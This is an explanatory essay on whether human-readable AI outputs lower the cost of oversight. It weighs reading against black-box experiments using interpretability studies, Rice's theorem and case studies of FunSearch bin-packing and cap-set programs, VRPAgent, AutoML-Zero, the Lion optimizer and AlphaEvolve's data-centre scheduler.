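# Whether Human-Readable AI Outputs Reduce the Cost of Oversight

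## What readable output is meant to save

Many AI systems produce output that a person can read. A language model given a scheduling problem may write a short program, a system that fits data may return a formula, and a reasoning model writes out pages of English before it answers. The neural networks behind these outputs can consist of billions of numbers, which nobody can follow line by line. The hope is that a person can instead check the code, formula or reasoning by reading it.

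Developers often present readable output as an advantage of their methods. FunSearch uses a language model to search for useful programs, and its developers wrote that these programs "tend to be interpretable". Herrmann and Pallez (2025) quote and dispute this claim in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes symbolic regression, which fits formulas to data, as a search for short expressions that people can inspect directly.

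In AI safety, readable output matters for oversight, which means checking that an AI system or its output does what people want, and catching it when it does not. Someone who cannot read a system has to learn about it through black-box experiments, varying the inputs and watching the outputs without using any text inside. Readable output saves work if reading it can replace most of these experiments, but adds work if the reader still has to run them all.

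### Readable and interpretable

An output is readable if a trained person can follow its notation line by line, as with code, algebra or English. Interpretability is a stricter standard. Under a widely used test from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (2016), a method is interpretable if the people who use it can "correctly and efficiently predict" what it will produce. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) adds that the user should also understand the cause of the results. Here, "interpretable" means meeting both conditions. Understanding the cause matters for oversight because someone who has only learned the usual pattern of outputs has little basis for predicting them when the inputs change.

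Herrmann and Pallez make the same distinction between the two words. They could read one of FunSearch's bin-packing programs, but they still had to study it by experiment, much as they would a black box.

*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) objects that the prediction test does not specify which tools the user may use. If she may use any tool, she can run an identical copy of a neural network, so every neural network is perfectly interpretable. If she may use none, most of modern science fails the test, because it depends on instruments. The objection to the wording is fair, but for oversight there is a natural place to draw the line. A reader may use a pencil, a calculator and reference books, but running the network or a copy of it counts as an experiment.

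Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes a stricter notion, simulatability, as the ability to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective. He also notes that a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) can be enormous while the path for any single input stays short. A person can trace one decision through such a tree without knowing what the rest of it does, so being able to follow one run of a system doesn't mean knowing how it behaves in general.

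*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people can work through small models by hand, including kinds generally considered readable. Each of the 1,000 participants got a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a tiny neural network, with instructions for every step of the arithmetic. They computed the yes-or-no output for one input, then the output after a small change to that input. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

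Of the 930 participants who passed an attention check and said they had really tried, 77% ran the decision tree correctly, against 64% for the logistic regression and 60% for the network. On the changed input, the score for the network dropped to 54%, which is statistically no better than guessing. Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, and their accuracy on decision trees clearly fell. Some people spent more than half an hour on a network. These were crowd workers, so the percentages are a poor guide to how professional engineers would do. But none of the models had more than five inputs, and most real software is far larger.

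*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) uses the same idea to measure how useful explanations are. People see explanations of some of a model's decisions and are then scored on how well they predict its output on new cases. A full list of a classifier's parameters is, as the paper notes, an entirely faithful explanation because it contains all the information needed for prediction, but few people could use it.

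### A simple account of cost

It helps to write the savings and the expenses down in one place. The following formula is bookkeeping introduced here to compare cases, and does not come from the literature:

Oversight cost = (reading hours × hourly wage) + (number of experiments × cost of each) + (chance of missing an error × loss if one gets through)

The first two terms show up on an invoice. The third is an expected loss, and nobody sees it until something breaks.

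Suppose an AI has written a program that decides which orders a warehouse ships first, and that an unnoticed mistake would cost the company $100,000. Readers earn $100 an hour and each experiment costs $50. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| | Experiments only | Reading helps | Reading misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | none | 10 hours: $1,000 | 10 hours: $1,000 |
| Experiments | 40: $2,000 | 10: $500 | 4: $200 |
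| Expected loss from a missed error | 5%: $5,000 | 2%: $2,000 | 10%: $10,000 |
| Total | $7,000 | $3,500 | $11,200 |

In the "reading helps" column, the total drops by half. The reader finds that the program treats orders differently in only three situations and aims ten tests at those. One of the three is so rare that forty random tests would probably never have hit it, so the chance of a missed error falls.

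In the "reading misleads" column, the reader reads for the same ten hours and is reassured. The variable names are clear and the comments describe a sensible policy, so four tests seem like enough. But the program departs from that policy when two orders tie. The company has spent $1,200 on checking, compared with $1,500 and $2,000 in the other two cases. This is $800 less than it would spend on experiments alone, but a rise in the chance of a missed error from 5% to 5.8% is enough to cancel that saving.

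Experimental evidence suggests that seeing inside a model can make people worse at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, everyone who had a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments. Some also saw the model's formula, with its coefficients, while others saw only a black box. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment.

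People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so the simple, visible model was more interpretable by Kim and colleagues' test. Yet they followed its advice no more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. People who could see a formula were also less likely to correct the model on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, where its predictions were far too high.

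The researchers suspect information overload. When they added a text that flagged the odd apartments, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. Participants in another of the experiments made their own estimate before they saw the model, and they were also better at correcting it. So the study supports the numbers in the "reading misleads" column better than the explanation behind them. A visible formula did raise the rate of missed errors, but perhaps more by distracting people than by reassuring them, and a simple change of procedure fixed the problem. The participants were laypeople looking at a linear formula, and programmers reading code might behave differently.

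### Understood once, or checked every time

The formula's result depends on how often somebody has to pay for the reading. Some outputs need to be read only once. For example, a company might adopt a scheduling rule that one person studies once and that then runs millions of times. Ten hours of reading at $100 an hour, spread over a million runs, costs a tenth of a cent per run. Even a month of difficult study may be affordable when spread over that many runs.

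When an AI produces an artifact once and a company runs it a million times, the work of reading it is spread over all those runs. The work of black-box testing is spread the same way, whether the company runs forty experiments or four thousand. Readability therefore helps mainly by exposing errors that tests would have missed. Those errors are damaging because the same fault can recur whenever an input triggers it.

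Other outputs arrive continuously. Coding agents propose changes all day, and a reasoning model writes a new chain of thought for every question. Understanding one output does little to help a reader understand the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team receives 200 AI-written changes a week and that reading each one carefully takes half an hour. That is 100 hours, or $10,000 a week at the same wage, and would occupy two or three people full time. The team may be tempted to skim, which moves the cost from the first term to the third, where it is harder to see. It could also have a second model do the reading, as in chain-of-thought monitoring, and accept whatever that model misses.

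An artifact can also need repeated review, as a stream of outputs does. If the AI rewrites the scheduling rule every month, or the warehouse starts selling different goods, someone has to do at least part of the reading again.

### Why reading a program may not reveal what it does

So far the reader has been able to work out what the program does, given enough hours. For some programs nobody can, however short they are. The standard example takes five lines:

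```
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
```

The loop starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. A beginner can learn to follow this in a few minutes. But reading the text gives no hint that the loop stops after 10 steps when it starts from 26, yet takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 when it starts from 27.

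The Collatz conjecture, which dates from 1937, is the claim that the loop reaches 1 from every positive starting number. Computers have confirmed it for all numbers up to 2.36 × 10²¹, but there is no proof. Petojević and Tamura (2026), in *Coalescence of orbits, natural density of invariant sets and primes*, list known results, starting with one by Terras and Everett that almost all starting numbers eventually lead to a smaller number. ProofAtlas, a website for formal mathematics, carries a September 2026 result by Lech Mazur that at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. Anyone with a little training can read this program and work through it by hand for any modest input, but nobody knows whether it always stops.

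Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, shows that the difficulty with the Collatz loop is general. No single method can take any program and always correctly answer a given question about its behaviour, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The theorem covers questions about behaviour, such as whether a program squares its input, but not questions about the program's text, such as whether it contains an if-statement.

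The proof starts by supposing that an infallible checker can tell whether a program squares its input. For any program A and any input to A, we can write a new program that first runs A on that input and then squares whatever number it is given. The new program squares the number if A stops, but never reaches that step if A runs forever. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore settle whether A stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can settle this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist. Much the same argument applies to checking whether a program leaks a password, which is why the theorem comes up in AI safety. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from the theorem that no general procedure can evaluate a non-trivial alignment property of a sufficiently general AI system over all inputs.

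The theorem rules out any single method that works on every program, but many programs are still easy to understand. If the Collatz loop had a counter that halted it after 1,000 steps, any programmer could see that it always stops. Großmann (2026) is pessimistic about general guarantees, but says in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that undecidability results describe the worst case and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

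The theorem also doesn't give experiments an advantage over reading. Großmann cites a result by Agarwal that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs. For example, watching the Collatz loop stop 2.36 × 10²¹ times doesn't establish that it always will.

An overseer can still answer questions about a program's text and base rules on the answers. For example, a company could reject every program that contains a command to delete files, provided the programming language offers no way to disguise one. The rule would reject some harmless programs in which the command never runs, but the check takes a fraction of a second and nobody has to work out what the rest of the program does.

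## Programs found by FunSearch: bin packing and cap sets

FunSearch is a program search method that generates many candidate programs, scores each one by running it, and builds on the best. Google DeepMind published it in December 2023 and later built the larger AlphaEvolve on the same idea. FunSearch's programs are a useful test of what people can achieve by reading code, because outside researchers have analyzed some of them line by line and the developers have described how they read one themselves.

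*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch works. The user supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program on test problems and returns a score. The user can also supply a skeleton, a fixed program with one function left for the language model to write. For bin packing and cap sets, that function gives each available option a priority, and the skeleton always takes the option with the highest priority.

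At each step, FunSearch puts two earlier functions into a prompt, favouring short ones with high scores, and the model writes a new version. The evaluator runs it. FunSearch discards any function that crashes, runs too long or gives an invalid answer, and stores the rest. It keeps ten separate populations of functions so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early, and periodically replaces the worst five with copies of good functions from the other five. A search takes around a million attempts.

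The developers' claim about interpretability is partly a comparison. They write that the programs "tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions", where a raw solution might be a list of several hundred vectors. A short program that generates the list is easier to learn from, but it may not be interpretable in the stricter sense that Herrmann and Pallez applied to the bin-packing programs.

### The bin-packing problem

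Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next appears. Companies face much the same problem when they assign computing jobs to machines. No known method finds the best packing quickly in every large case, so people use heuristics, which are rules that usually give good solutions but don't guarantee them.

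Three heuristics are standard:

- FirstFit uses the first bin in the list that has room.
- BestFit uses the fullest bin that has room.
- WorstFit uses the emptiest bin that already contains something.

All three open a new bin only when the item fits in none of the bins already in use.

### A program that reading explained

FunSearch evolved a program, which Herrmann and Pallez call c12, for bins with a capacity of 150 and items with sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100. The program is a list of if-then statements. For each bin, it calculates the space that would remain after adding the item, then looks up a score.

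Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and three bins have room for it:

| Space in the bin now | Space after adding the item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2 | 4 |
| 75 | 15 | 0.97 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.99 |

c12 puts the item in the bin where it leaves 2 units free, as BestFit would. Without that bin, BestFit would choose the one where the item leaves 15 units free, but c12 would choose the one where it leaves 30.

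An empty bin also scores 0.99 and is always available, so c12 never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units. Removing ten of its 25 lines would therefore not change any decision.

The reason is that no item is smaller than 20. A bin with 15 units left can never take another item, so that space is lost, but a bin with 30 units left can still take an item of between 20 and 30. This policy leaves more bins half-full, so it helps only if enough items arrive to fill them. When Herrmann and Pallez ran the program on 1,000 random sequences, it did worse than BestFit on sequences of fewer than 90 items but used about 2% fewer bins with 500 items.

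FunSearch's developers had noticed that several of its programs choose the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight. Herrmann and Pallez made this observation more precise and wrote a simpler program with two cut-offs, 7 and 21. On 1,000 sequences of 500 items, it used as many bins as c12 in 68.8% of cases and differed by one bin in the rest. They ran experiments mainly to confirm and measure what they had already understood from reading the code.

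### A program that reading did not explain

The next program, c14, is for bins with a capacity of 100 and items from a Weibull distribution, which in this case is roughly bell-shaped. The sizes cluster around 40, and only about 8% of items are smaller than 20. The program starts by giving each bin the score

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

where s is the size of the item, b is the space left in the bin and c is the capacity. Nearly full bins get high values and nearly empty ones get low values. The next line reverses the sign for every bin except one that the item would fill exactly. Up to this point a reader can state the policy: fill a bin exactly if possible, and otherwise open a new one.

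Then the program subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list. A bin's place in the list has nothing to do with how well the item fits, but it now affects the decision. The following example applies the formula to an item of size 50, with two bins in use and one empty bin:

| Space in each bin, in list order | Scores before the subtraction | Scores after it | Choice |
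|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 75, 100 | −42, −15, −4 | −42, 27, 11 | The bin with 75 |
| 75, 55, 100 | −15, −42, −4 | −15, −27, 38 | A new bin |

Both rows have the same bins, but swapping the first two bins changes the outcome. Anyone with a calculator can work out a single decision this way. It is much harder to see what the program does over thousands of items, because every placement changes the scores that later decisions depend on.

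Herrmann and Pallez say that they could interpret the code by reading alone only up to this subtraction, and from there they relied on experiments. They had noticed that, after the subtraction, a bin ranks high if it is nearly empty or if the bin before it is nearly full, so they compared c14 with WorstFit, item by item, over a sequence of 50,000 items.

When c14 and WorstFit both used a partly filled bin, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin where WorstFit would have used a partly filled one. Herrmann and Pallez found that in those cases, WorstFit's choice would usually have left less than about 20 units of space. So c14's policy is roughly to fill a bin exactly if possible, otherwise to use WorstFit if that would leave more than 20 units, and otherwise to open a new bin.

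The number 20 appears nowhere in the code. The description is also only approximate, and c14 departs from it often enough for the difference to show in the paper's plots. Arriving at this description took scheduling expertise and several rounds of experiments, including failed attempts that were left out of the paper. The paper does not give the number of hours this took, so the effort of reading the code cannot be quantified.

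Herrmann and Pallez also studied a program from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a later system in which the language model writes a short English description of each idea along with the code. The EoH program is less opaque than c14 because a bin's score depends only on that bin and the item. But the score combines exponentials, a square root and a bonus of 0.5 for any bin with more than four times as much space as the item needs, and Herrmann and Pallez found it hard to explain why this works. The comments in the code are not a reliable guide either. One gives the bonus's purpose as "to penalize large bins", but the bonus makes those bins more likely to be chosen.

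### A simpler rule with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez concluded that all three programs succeed for the same basic reason, and they wrote the idea down as a rule with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item would leave at most a units in some bin, put it in the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, consider only the bins that would have more than about b units left, and choose among them with FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
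3. If there are no such bins, open a new one.

They tried different values of a and b for each distribution. The best versions used slightly fewer bins than the programs that the language models had written:

| Item sizes | Best version | Compared with BestFit | Compared with the evolved programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | FirstFit, a = 5, b = 24 | 2.71% fewer bins | 0.71% fewer than c12 |
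| Weibull | WorstFit, a = 1, b = 21 | 3.39% fewer bins | 0.12% fewer than c14, 0.15% fewer than EoH |

The new rule's gains over the evolved programs are small, particularly for the Weibull items. Its larger advantage is that people can reason about it. For example, Herrmann and Pallez could tell without an experiment that it would do badly on a long run of very small items. With a capacity of 100 and b = 21, such items would fill each bin to only about 79 units, so the rule would need roughly 27% more bins than necessary. An engineer who knows this can watch for a change in item sizes.

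Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart had already shown in a benchmarking study that the evolved programs also fail when the sizes change. Herrmann and Pallez confirmed this on further distributions, and on one of them c14 did so badly that its results did not fit on the graph. The comparison favours their new rule, because they chose new thresholds for it on each distribution but left c12 and c14 unchanged. They acknowledge that their rule would be just as specialised with fixed thresholds. But all their experiments, including the tuning, ran within minutes on a laptop, whereas an engineer cannot tell from c14's code which number to change.

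### Was c14 really a black box?

Herrmann and Pallez say that their experiments on c14 were "no different" from what a fully black-box algorithm would have required. This seems slightly too strong. They learned from the code that c14 looks for exact fits, and a feature of the code made them think of WorstFit. But a researcher without the code would probably have compared the program with BestFit, FirstFit and WorstFit anyway, since there are only three standard rules to try, so reading the code may have saved a couple of comparisons. They had also worked out c12, which has a similar gap between the fits it accepts, and this may have made a threshold easier to spot.

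They concede that it may have helped to know in advance that something better than BestFit existed. This knowledge was valuable, but it came from the programs' scores, so they would have had it without seeing the code.

One can also object to their test of interpretability. They ask whether someone looking at the code could have predicted that the program would beat BestFit. A person could fail this test and still be able to predict what the program will do with the next item, which is easier. Still, the harder question matters to a company whose products may change, and two specialists could not answer it from the code.

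Some indirect evidence suggests that other readers did no better. When Herrmann and Pallez checked in October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper, and 91 mentioned bin packing. They found none that built on the ideas in its bin-packing programs. Later researchers generated new programs instead. Few of them may have cared about these particular item sizes, as Herrmann and Pallez suspect, so the lack of follow-up work doesn't prove that people tried to understand the programs and failed.

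### A symmetry in the cap-set program

Reading the programs was much more useful in FunSearch's work on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries of 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With two entries per vector, there are nine possible vectors, and the largest cap set has four of them. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only for vectors with up to six entries.

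For vectors with eight entries, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any previously known. Nobody has to read the program to trust this result. For any two vectors, exactly one other vector would make the sum zero, so a computer can check the whole set by looking up that vector for each of the 130,816 pairs. The developers read the program because they wanted to understand the set.

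The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes how the team did this. They started with the vectors, in the order in which the program had added them. The first 128 contained no zeros and made up exactly half of all the vectors without zeros. To find out which half, the team went back to the code and saw that the priority depends heavily on whether certain pairs of entries match. There are three such pairs, and the set contains exactly those zero-free vectors in which at least two pairs match. Matching pairs were also part of the rule for the remaining 384 vectors, but the team had to analyse the vectors further to find the other conditions.

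The clearest benefit came in a related problem, which is to determine how fast the largest cap sets grow as the vectors get longer. Mathematicians measure this growth with a number called the capacity, which is at most 2.756. They prove lower bounds on it using admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found a complete admissible set of 792 vectors with 12 entries each, which raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

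When the developers read the program behind this set, they saw that it treats the 12 positions as four groups of three, such as positions 0, 4 and 8, and never compares entries from different groups. To see the pattern more clearly, they ran FunSearch again with a slightly different score, which penalised a program for giving high priority to vectors that the skeleton then had to reject. The resulting program was longer but easier to understand, because its priorities matched the final set more closely.

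The team could now see that rotating the three entries within any group leaves a vector's priority unchanged. The finished set could still have lacked this symmetry, because the skeleton skips vectors that would break the rules. So the team checked the set directly and found that it was symmetric.

They then guessed that larger symmetric sets might exist, and restricted the search to those. There are about 14.3 million vectors with 15 entries, but only 16,807 combinations to consider if each group of three entries is one of seven allowed patterns. FunSearch had failed to find a complete set of 3,003 vectors with 15 entries without the restriction, but two of five runs succeeded with it. According to the supplement, such a run costs $800 to $1,400 for about two million programs. Further symmetric sets, with up to 24 entries per vector, raised the lower bound again.

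The team got the idea of looking for this kind of symmetry from the code. Without the code, a computer could still have quickly tested all 15,400 ways to divide 12 positions into four groups of three, but someone would first have had to think of looking. Misreading the program would also have done little harm, because the check on the finished set would have exposed the mistake at once. There was no such check for c14, because the question was how a rule behaves over long random sequences, which has to be measured by experiment.

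The developers were reading programs from their own system, and they naturally highlighted a success. They also published programs for several other mathematical problems. One of these is a couple of lines long and matches the best known results for a problem about graphs. They don't explain that program, but they hope mathematicians will analyse it.

### Experts reading delivery-routing code

In *VRPAgent*, Hottung, Berto and colleagues (2025) had three specialists assess programs for planning delivery routes. VRPAgent starts with a set of routes and improves it by repeatedly removing some customers and putting them back one at a time, each in the best available position. A language model writes the code that decides which customers to remove and in what order to reinsert them. The best programs slightly outperformed leading methods designed by people.

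The researchers worked to make the code readable. They penalised long programs during the search, and in one test a stronger penalty halved the length with little loss of quality. After the search, they had a language model add comments and reorganise the code, then checked that it still performed as well.

The three readers had 18, 15 and 8 years of experience in writing heuristics. All were co-authors of the paper, so they were not neutral, and the team says the exercise was not a scientific study. They found the code well structured and mostly easy to follow, and recognised many of its parts from earlier work. But Hottung and colleagues write that they are "unable to fully answer" the question of how it achieves such good results.

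They tested 33 components across three types of routing problem using ablation, which means removing one part of a system and measuring what changes. Removing 13 of the components made the results measurably worse, and removing 18 made no detectable difference. Removing the other two improved the results slightly, but with this many tests, one or two such findings could be due to chance.

The ablations supported some of the experts' impressions better than others. One expert said that a rule that orders customers by how close they are to the other removed customers appeared to be new, and removing it made the routes longer. The same expert described another rule, apparently one that combines five properties of each customer, as potentially new and well motivated, but removing it made no measurable difference. The expert may still have been right, because a rule can be new and sensible without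 adding much. The program also picks at random from ten rules, including this one, so the other nine could easily have made up for its absence. But only one of the ten had a measurable effect, and nobody could have learned which one from the text.

These experiments took a lot of computing time compared with the time an expert needs to read the programs. The 36 versions, including the unaltered programs, each ran ten times on 500 problems, with a minute per problem. That comes to about 3,000 hours on a single processor core, or two days on 64 cores. A search for a new program takes about nine hours on 64 cores, so in this case finding out which parts of the programs mattered took several times as much computing as generating a program.

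### Studying programs without reading them

Some researchers don't read the programs at all. Van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, studied programs that a language model had written to find the lowest point of a mathematical function. They compared six versions of the search method, with five runs of 100 programs each. That made 3,000 programs, more than most teams would have time to read.

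The researchers recorded every point that each program tried and summarised its behaviour in about a dozen numbers, including how widely the program searched, how often it stayed close to the best point so far, and how long it went without improving. The better programs tended to concentrate their search around their best point and get stuck less. The researchers also tracked code length and found that the most successful version of the search method improved its programs without making them much longer.

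This method treats readable programs as black boxes, and it takes little extra effort once the programs have run. The evidence is limited, because the functions had only five variables and each method had only five runs. A correlation between searching locally and scoring well describes what good programs have in common, but an engineer can't use it to decide which line of a particular program to change or to predict what the program will do on a different kind of problem.

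Another way to save reading time is to have a language model explain the program. In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) used ChatGPT to describe factory scheduling rules produced by an evolutionary search. The rules are long nested formulas built from quantities such as processing time, queue length and slack, which is the time a job has to spare before its deadline. Xu and colleagues say the explanations make the rules more transparent, but they report no test of whether readers could better predict a rule's decisions.

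In one of the printed examples, ChatGPT wrongly explains that a rule "optimizes routing using slack and transport times". The formula includes transport time but not slack. A factory manager who believed the explanation would expect the rule to react when a job was running out of time, which it cannot do directly. Anyone can catch this error in seconds by looking for "slack" in the formula. Checking a claim about what the rule achieves, such as reducing bottlenecks, would take much longer because someone would have to run the rule in a simulated factory.

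## The Lion optimizer and Google's data-centre scheduler

Google researchers were working out how to explain evolved programs several years before FunSearch. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang et al., 2020) evolved complete machine-learning algorithms from 65 basic mathematical operations, starting with empty programs and changing them at random. The search used no language model, so the code had no comments and its variables had names like s4 and v3. The best algorithm distinguished two kinds of small image with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a simple neural network designed by people.

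To understand the evolved code, the team used a procedure with four steps:

1. Software traced which instructions affected the final prediction and deleted the rest.
2. The researchers looked for pieces of code that had appeared in many independent searches, and guessed that these were useful.
3. They removed one piece at a time, retuned all the constants that remained, and measured the accuracy again.
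4. They inserted the pieces that mattered into simpler algorithms to see if they helped there too.

Deleting the useless instructions requires only reading the program's text. Looking for recurring code is also reading, but someone has to run many searches first. Removing pieces and inserting them elsewhere are experiments. Retuning the constants makes the comparison fair, since the old values may suit only the complete program.

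Real and colleagues picked out six interesting pieces of the best algorithm. Removing two of them made no significant difference. Of the other four, a form of weight averaging mattered most, raising accuracy by 4.11 percentage points, while adding random noise to the input raised it by only 0.16. An expert had thought all six worth testing, so reading the algorithm narrowed down the list of experiments, but the experiments were still needed to find out which pieces mattered.

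The researchers could not explain some of the recurring code. When the task had ten categories of image, 24 out of 30 searches produced algorithms that set their learning rate (the size of each adjustment) from the average of their own weights. None of the 30 searches in a two-category control produced such an algorithm. The researchers could read the code and were confident that the pattern was not due to chance, but they write that they "do not know the reason".

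Reading was more useful for finding a fault. Some algorithms did well on the small images used in the search but much worse on larger ones, and retuning every constant didn't help. By reading the code, the team found that one algorithm calculated its learning rate from the length of a vector, which happened to be a good value only for small images. They replaced the calculation with a tunable constant, and the performance recovered. A black-box test would have shown the drop in accuracy but not the line of code that caused it. Real and colleagues call this analysis time-consuming but don't say how many hours it took.

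### How Lion became three lines

An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a better one, starting from the popular optimizer AdamW. The search used about 3,000 days of computing on Google's specialised chips. It led to Lion, which Google now uses to train a model for its search advertising.

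By the end of a typical search, about 70% of the statements in a program did nothing, and software could remove them automatically. The researchers simplified the rest by hand:

| In the program | What they did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A cosh function | Deleted it | The program overwrites the result before using it |
| An arcsin function and a limit on the gradient | Deleted both | Training went just as well without them |
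| A number divided by the square root of its own square | Replaced it with the number's sign | Algebra |
| Two averaging steps, with constants near 0.9 and 1.1 | Kept one stored average, with a constant of 0.99 | Algebra, after rounding |

Only the second row needed an experiment. The rounding in the last row matters more than it seems to. The program's actual constants were 0.899 and 1.109, which multiply to 0.997. An average with that constant covers roughly 330 training steps, compared with 100 for Lion. The published optimizer therefore differs slightly from the one the search found, but this did no harm because Chen and colleagues tested the simplified version directly.

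For each weight w, Lion stores a running average m of past gradients. A gradient g measures how the error would change if the weight increased slightly. At every step, Lion does the following:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Lion uses only the sign of c, which is +1 or −1, so the size of c doesn't affect the update. For example, if m is 0.5 and the new gradient is −2, then c is 0.25 and, apart from the decay, Lion reduces the weight by η. If the new gradient were −5, c would be −0.05 and Lion would increase the weight by η.

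A specialist can learn from these lines that Lion needs to store one number per weight, while AdamW needs two, and that Lion's steps tend to be larger. Lion should therefore have a lower learning rate and, to compensate, a higher weight decay. In the three examples that Chen and colleagues list, Lion's learning rate is ten times lower than AdamW's and its weight decay is ten times higher.

But it is hard to tell from Lion's formula where it works well or which settings it needs, so its developers had to run experiments. Lion raised the accuracy of one image model by about two percentage points, but made no difference to how well language models predicted text from a very large dataset. On an image model, it worked best with 4,096 examples per training step, compared with 256 for AdamW. Replacing its two constants, 0.9 and 0.99, with a single one made the results worse.

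### The theory behind Lion

Lion solves a somewhat different problem from the one it appears to solve. A 2024 paper by a group led by Lizhang Chen proved that it minimises the error subject to the constraint that every weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ (recounted in Jiang and Zhang, 2025, *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings*).

The weights end up in this range because of the update rule. Chen and colleagues used a decay of 10 for one image model, which gives a limit of 0.1. If a weight is 0.3, the decay term λw is 3 and the sign term is either +1 or −1. The total is at least 2, so the weight must fall, whatever the data. By the same arithmetic, a weight already within the limit can't leave it as long as ηλ is no more than 1.

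The update can also be written as

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ × (−sign(c)/λ)

In this form, each step moves the weights a small fraction of the way towards a corner of the permitted region. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for constrained problems, works this way. Jiang and Zhang credit Sfyraki and Wang (2025) with recognising Lion as a special case of the algorithm's stochastic version, which uses noisy gradients.

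Proving that training with Lion converges takes more work. Jiang and Zhang proved that, under standard assumptions, the average size of the gradient shrinks at least as fast as √d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of weights and T is the number of steps. Halving this bound therefore takes 16 times as many steps. They also proposed a modified Lion that needs only eight times as many. Unlike an earlier proof by Dong and others, theirs does not assume that the error grows without limit as the weights do.

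The theorem requires the decay λ to be at most 1/(2ηT). In Chen and colleagues' largest language-model run, which had about 100,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.0001, the limit was 0.05 and the decay was 0.01. But the image model with a decay of 10 had a similar number of steps and the same learning rate, so its decay was nearly 200 times the limit. For that model, the results about constrained problems are more relevant.

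None of these guarantees explains why Lion often beats AdamW. Ordinary gradient descent, which is much older, also has a guarantee that improves with T^(1/4).

The short formula was nevertheless very useful for finding the theory. Someone who plotted the weights during training might have noticed that they never passed 1/λ, but could not have been sure that this would hold for the next dataset. With the formula, a few lines of algebra prove it for every dataset. Such a short proof would not be possible if the optimizer were itself a large neural network, as in some earlier research. Many people also use the same three-line formula, so the same proof applies to all of them.

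The theory was not obvious from the formula, though. Specialists found it after Lion's discoverers had published the rule and tested it widely. Users who relied on those tests could train good models without knowing about the limit. They might run into trouble if they chose a high decay for a network that needed large weights, and the theory can help them foresee this.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

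In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch. One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Assigning these jobs is a version of bin packing in which each job has at least two sizes, because it needs both processor time and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, that processing power is stranded until a job finishes. The program scores the machines that could take a job, so that Borg can choose one that strands less capacity.

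According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026), the function is simple and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. But this saving comes from packing jobs better, so an unreadable rule that made the same choices would save just as much.

Google DeepMind said it preferred readable code because such code is easier to interpret, debug, deploy and predict. These reasons are plausible for a short scoring function. If Borg puts a job on an unexpected machine, an engineer can recalculate the scores by hand and see which quantity was responsible. She can also work out on paper how the function would score an unusual job before it arrives. If a neural network did the scoring, she would have to run it on many similar jobs and infer the cause of the placement from the pattern of results.

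However, Google DeepMind reported no measurements of these benefits. A useful study would compare this function with an unreadable scheduler on the hours engineers spent reviewing and debugging each one and the number of faults they missed. Without that comparison, the scheduler is evidence that a large company values readable code for an important system, but not of how much oversight effort readable code saves.

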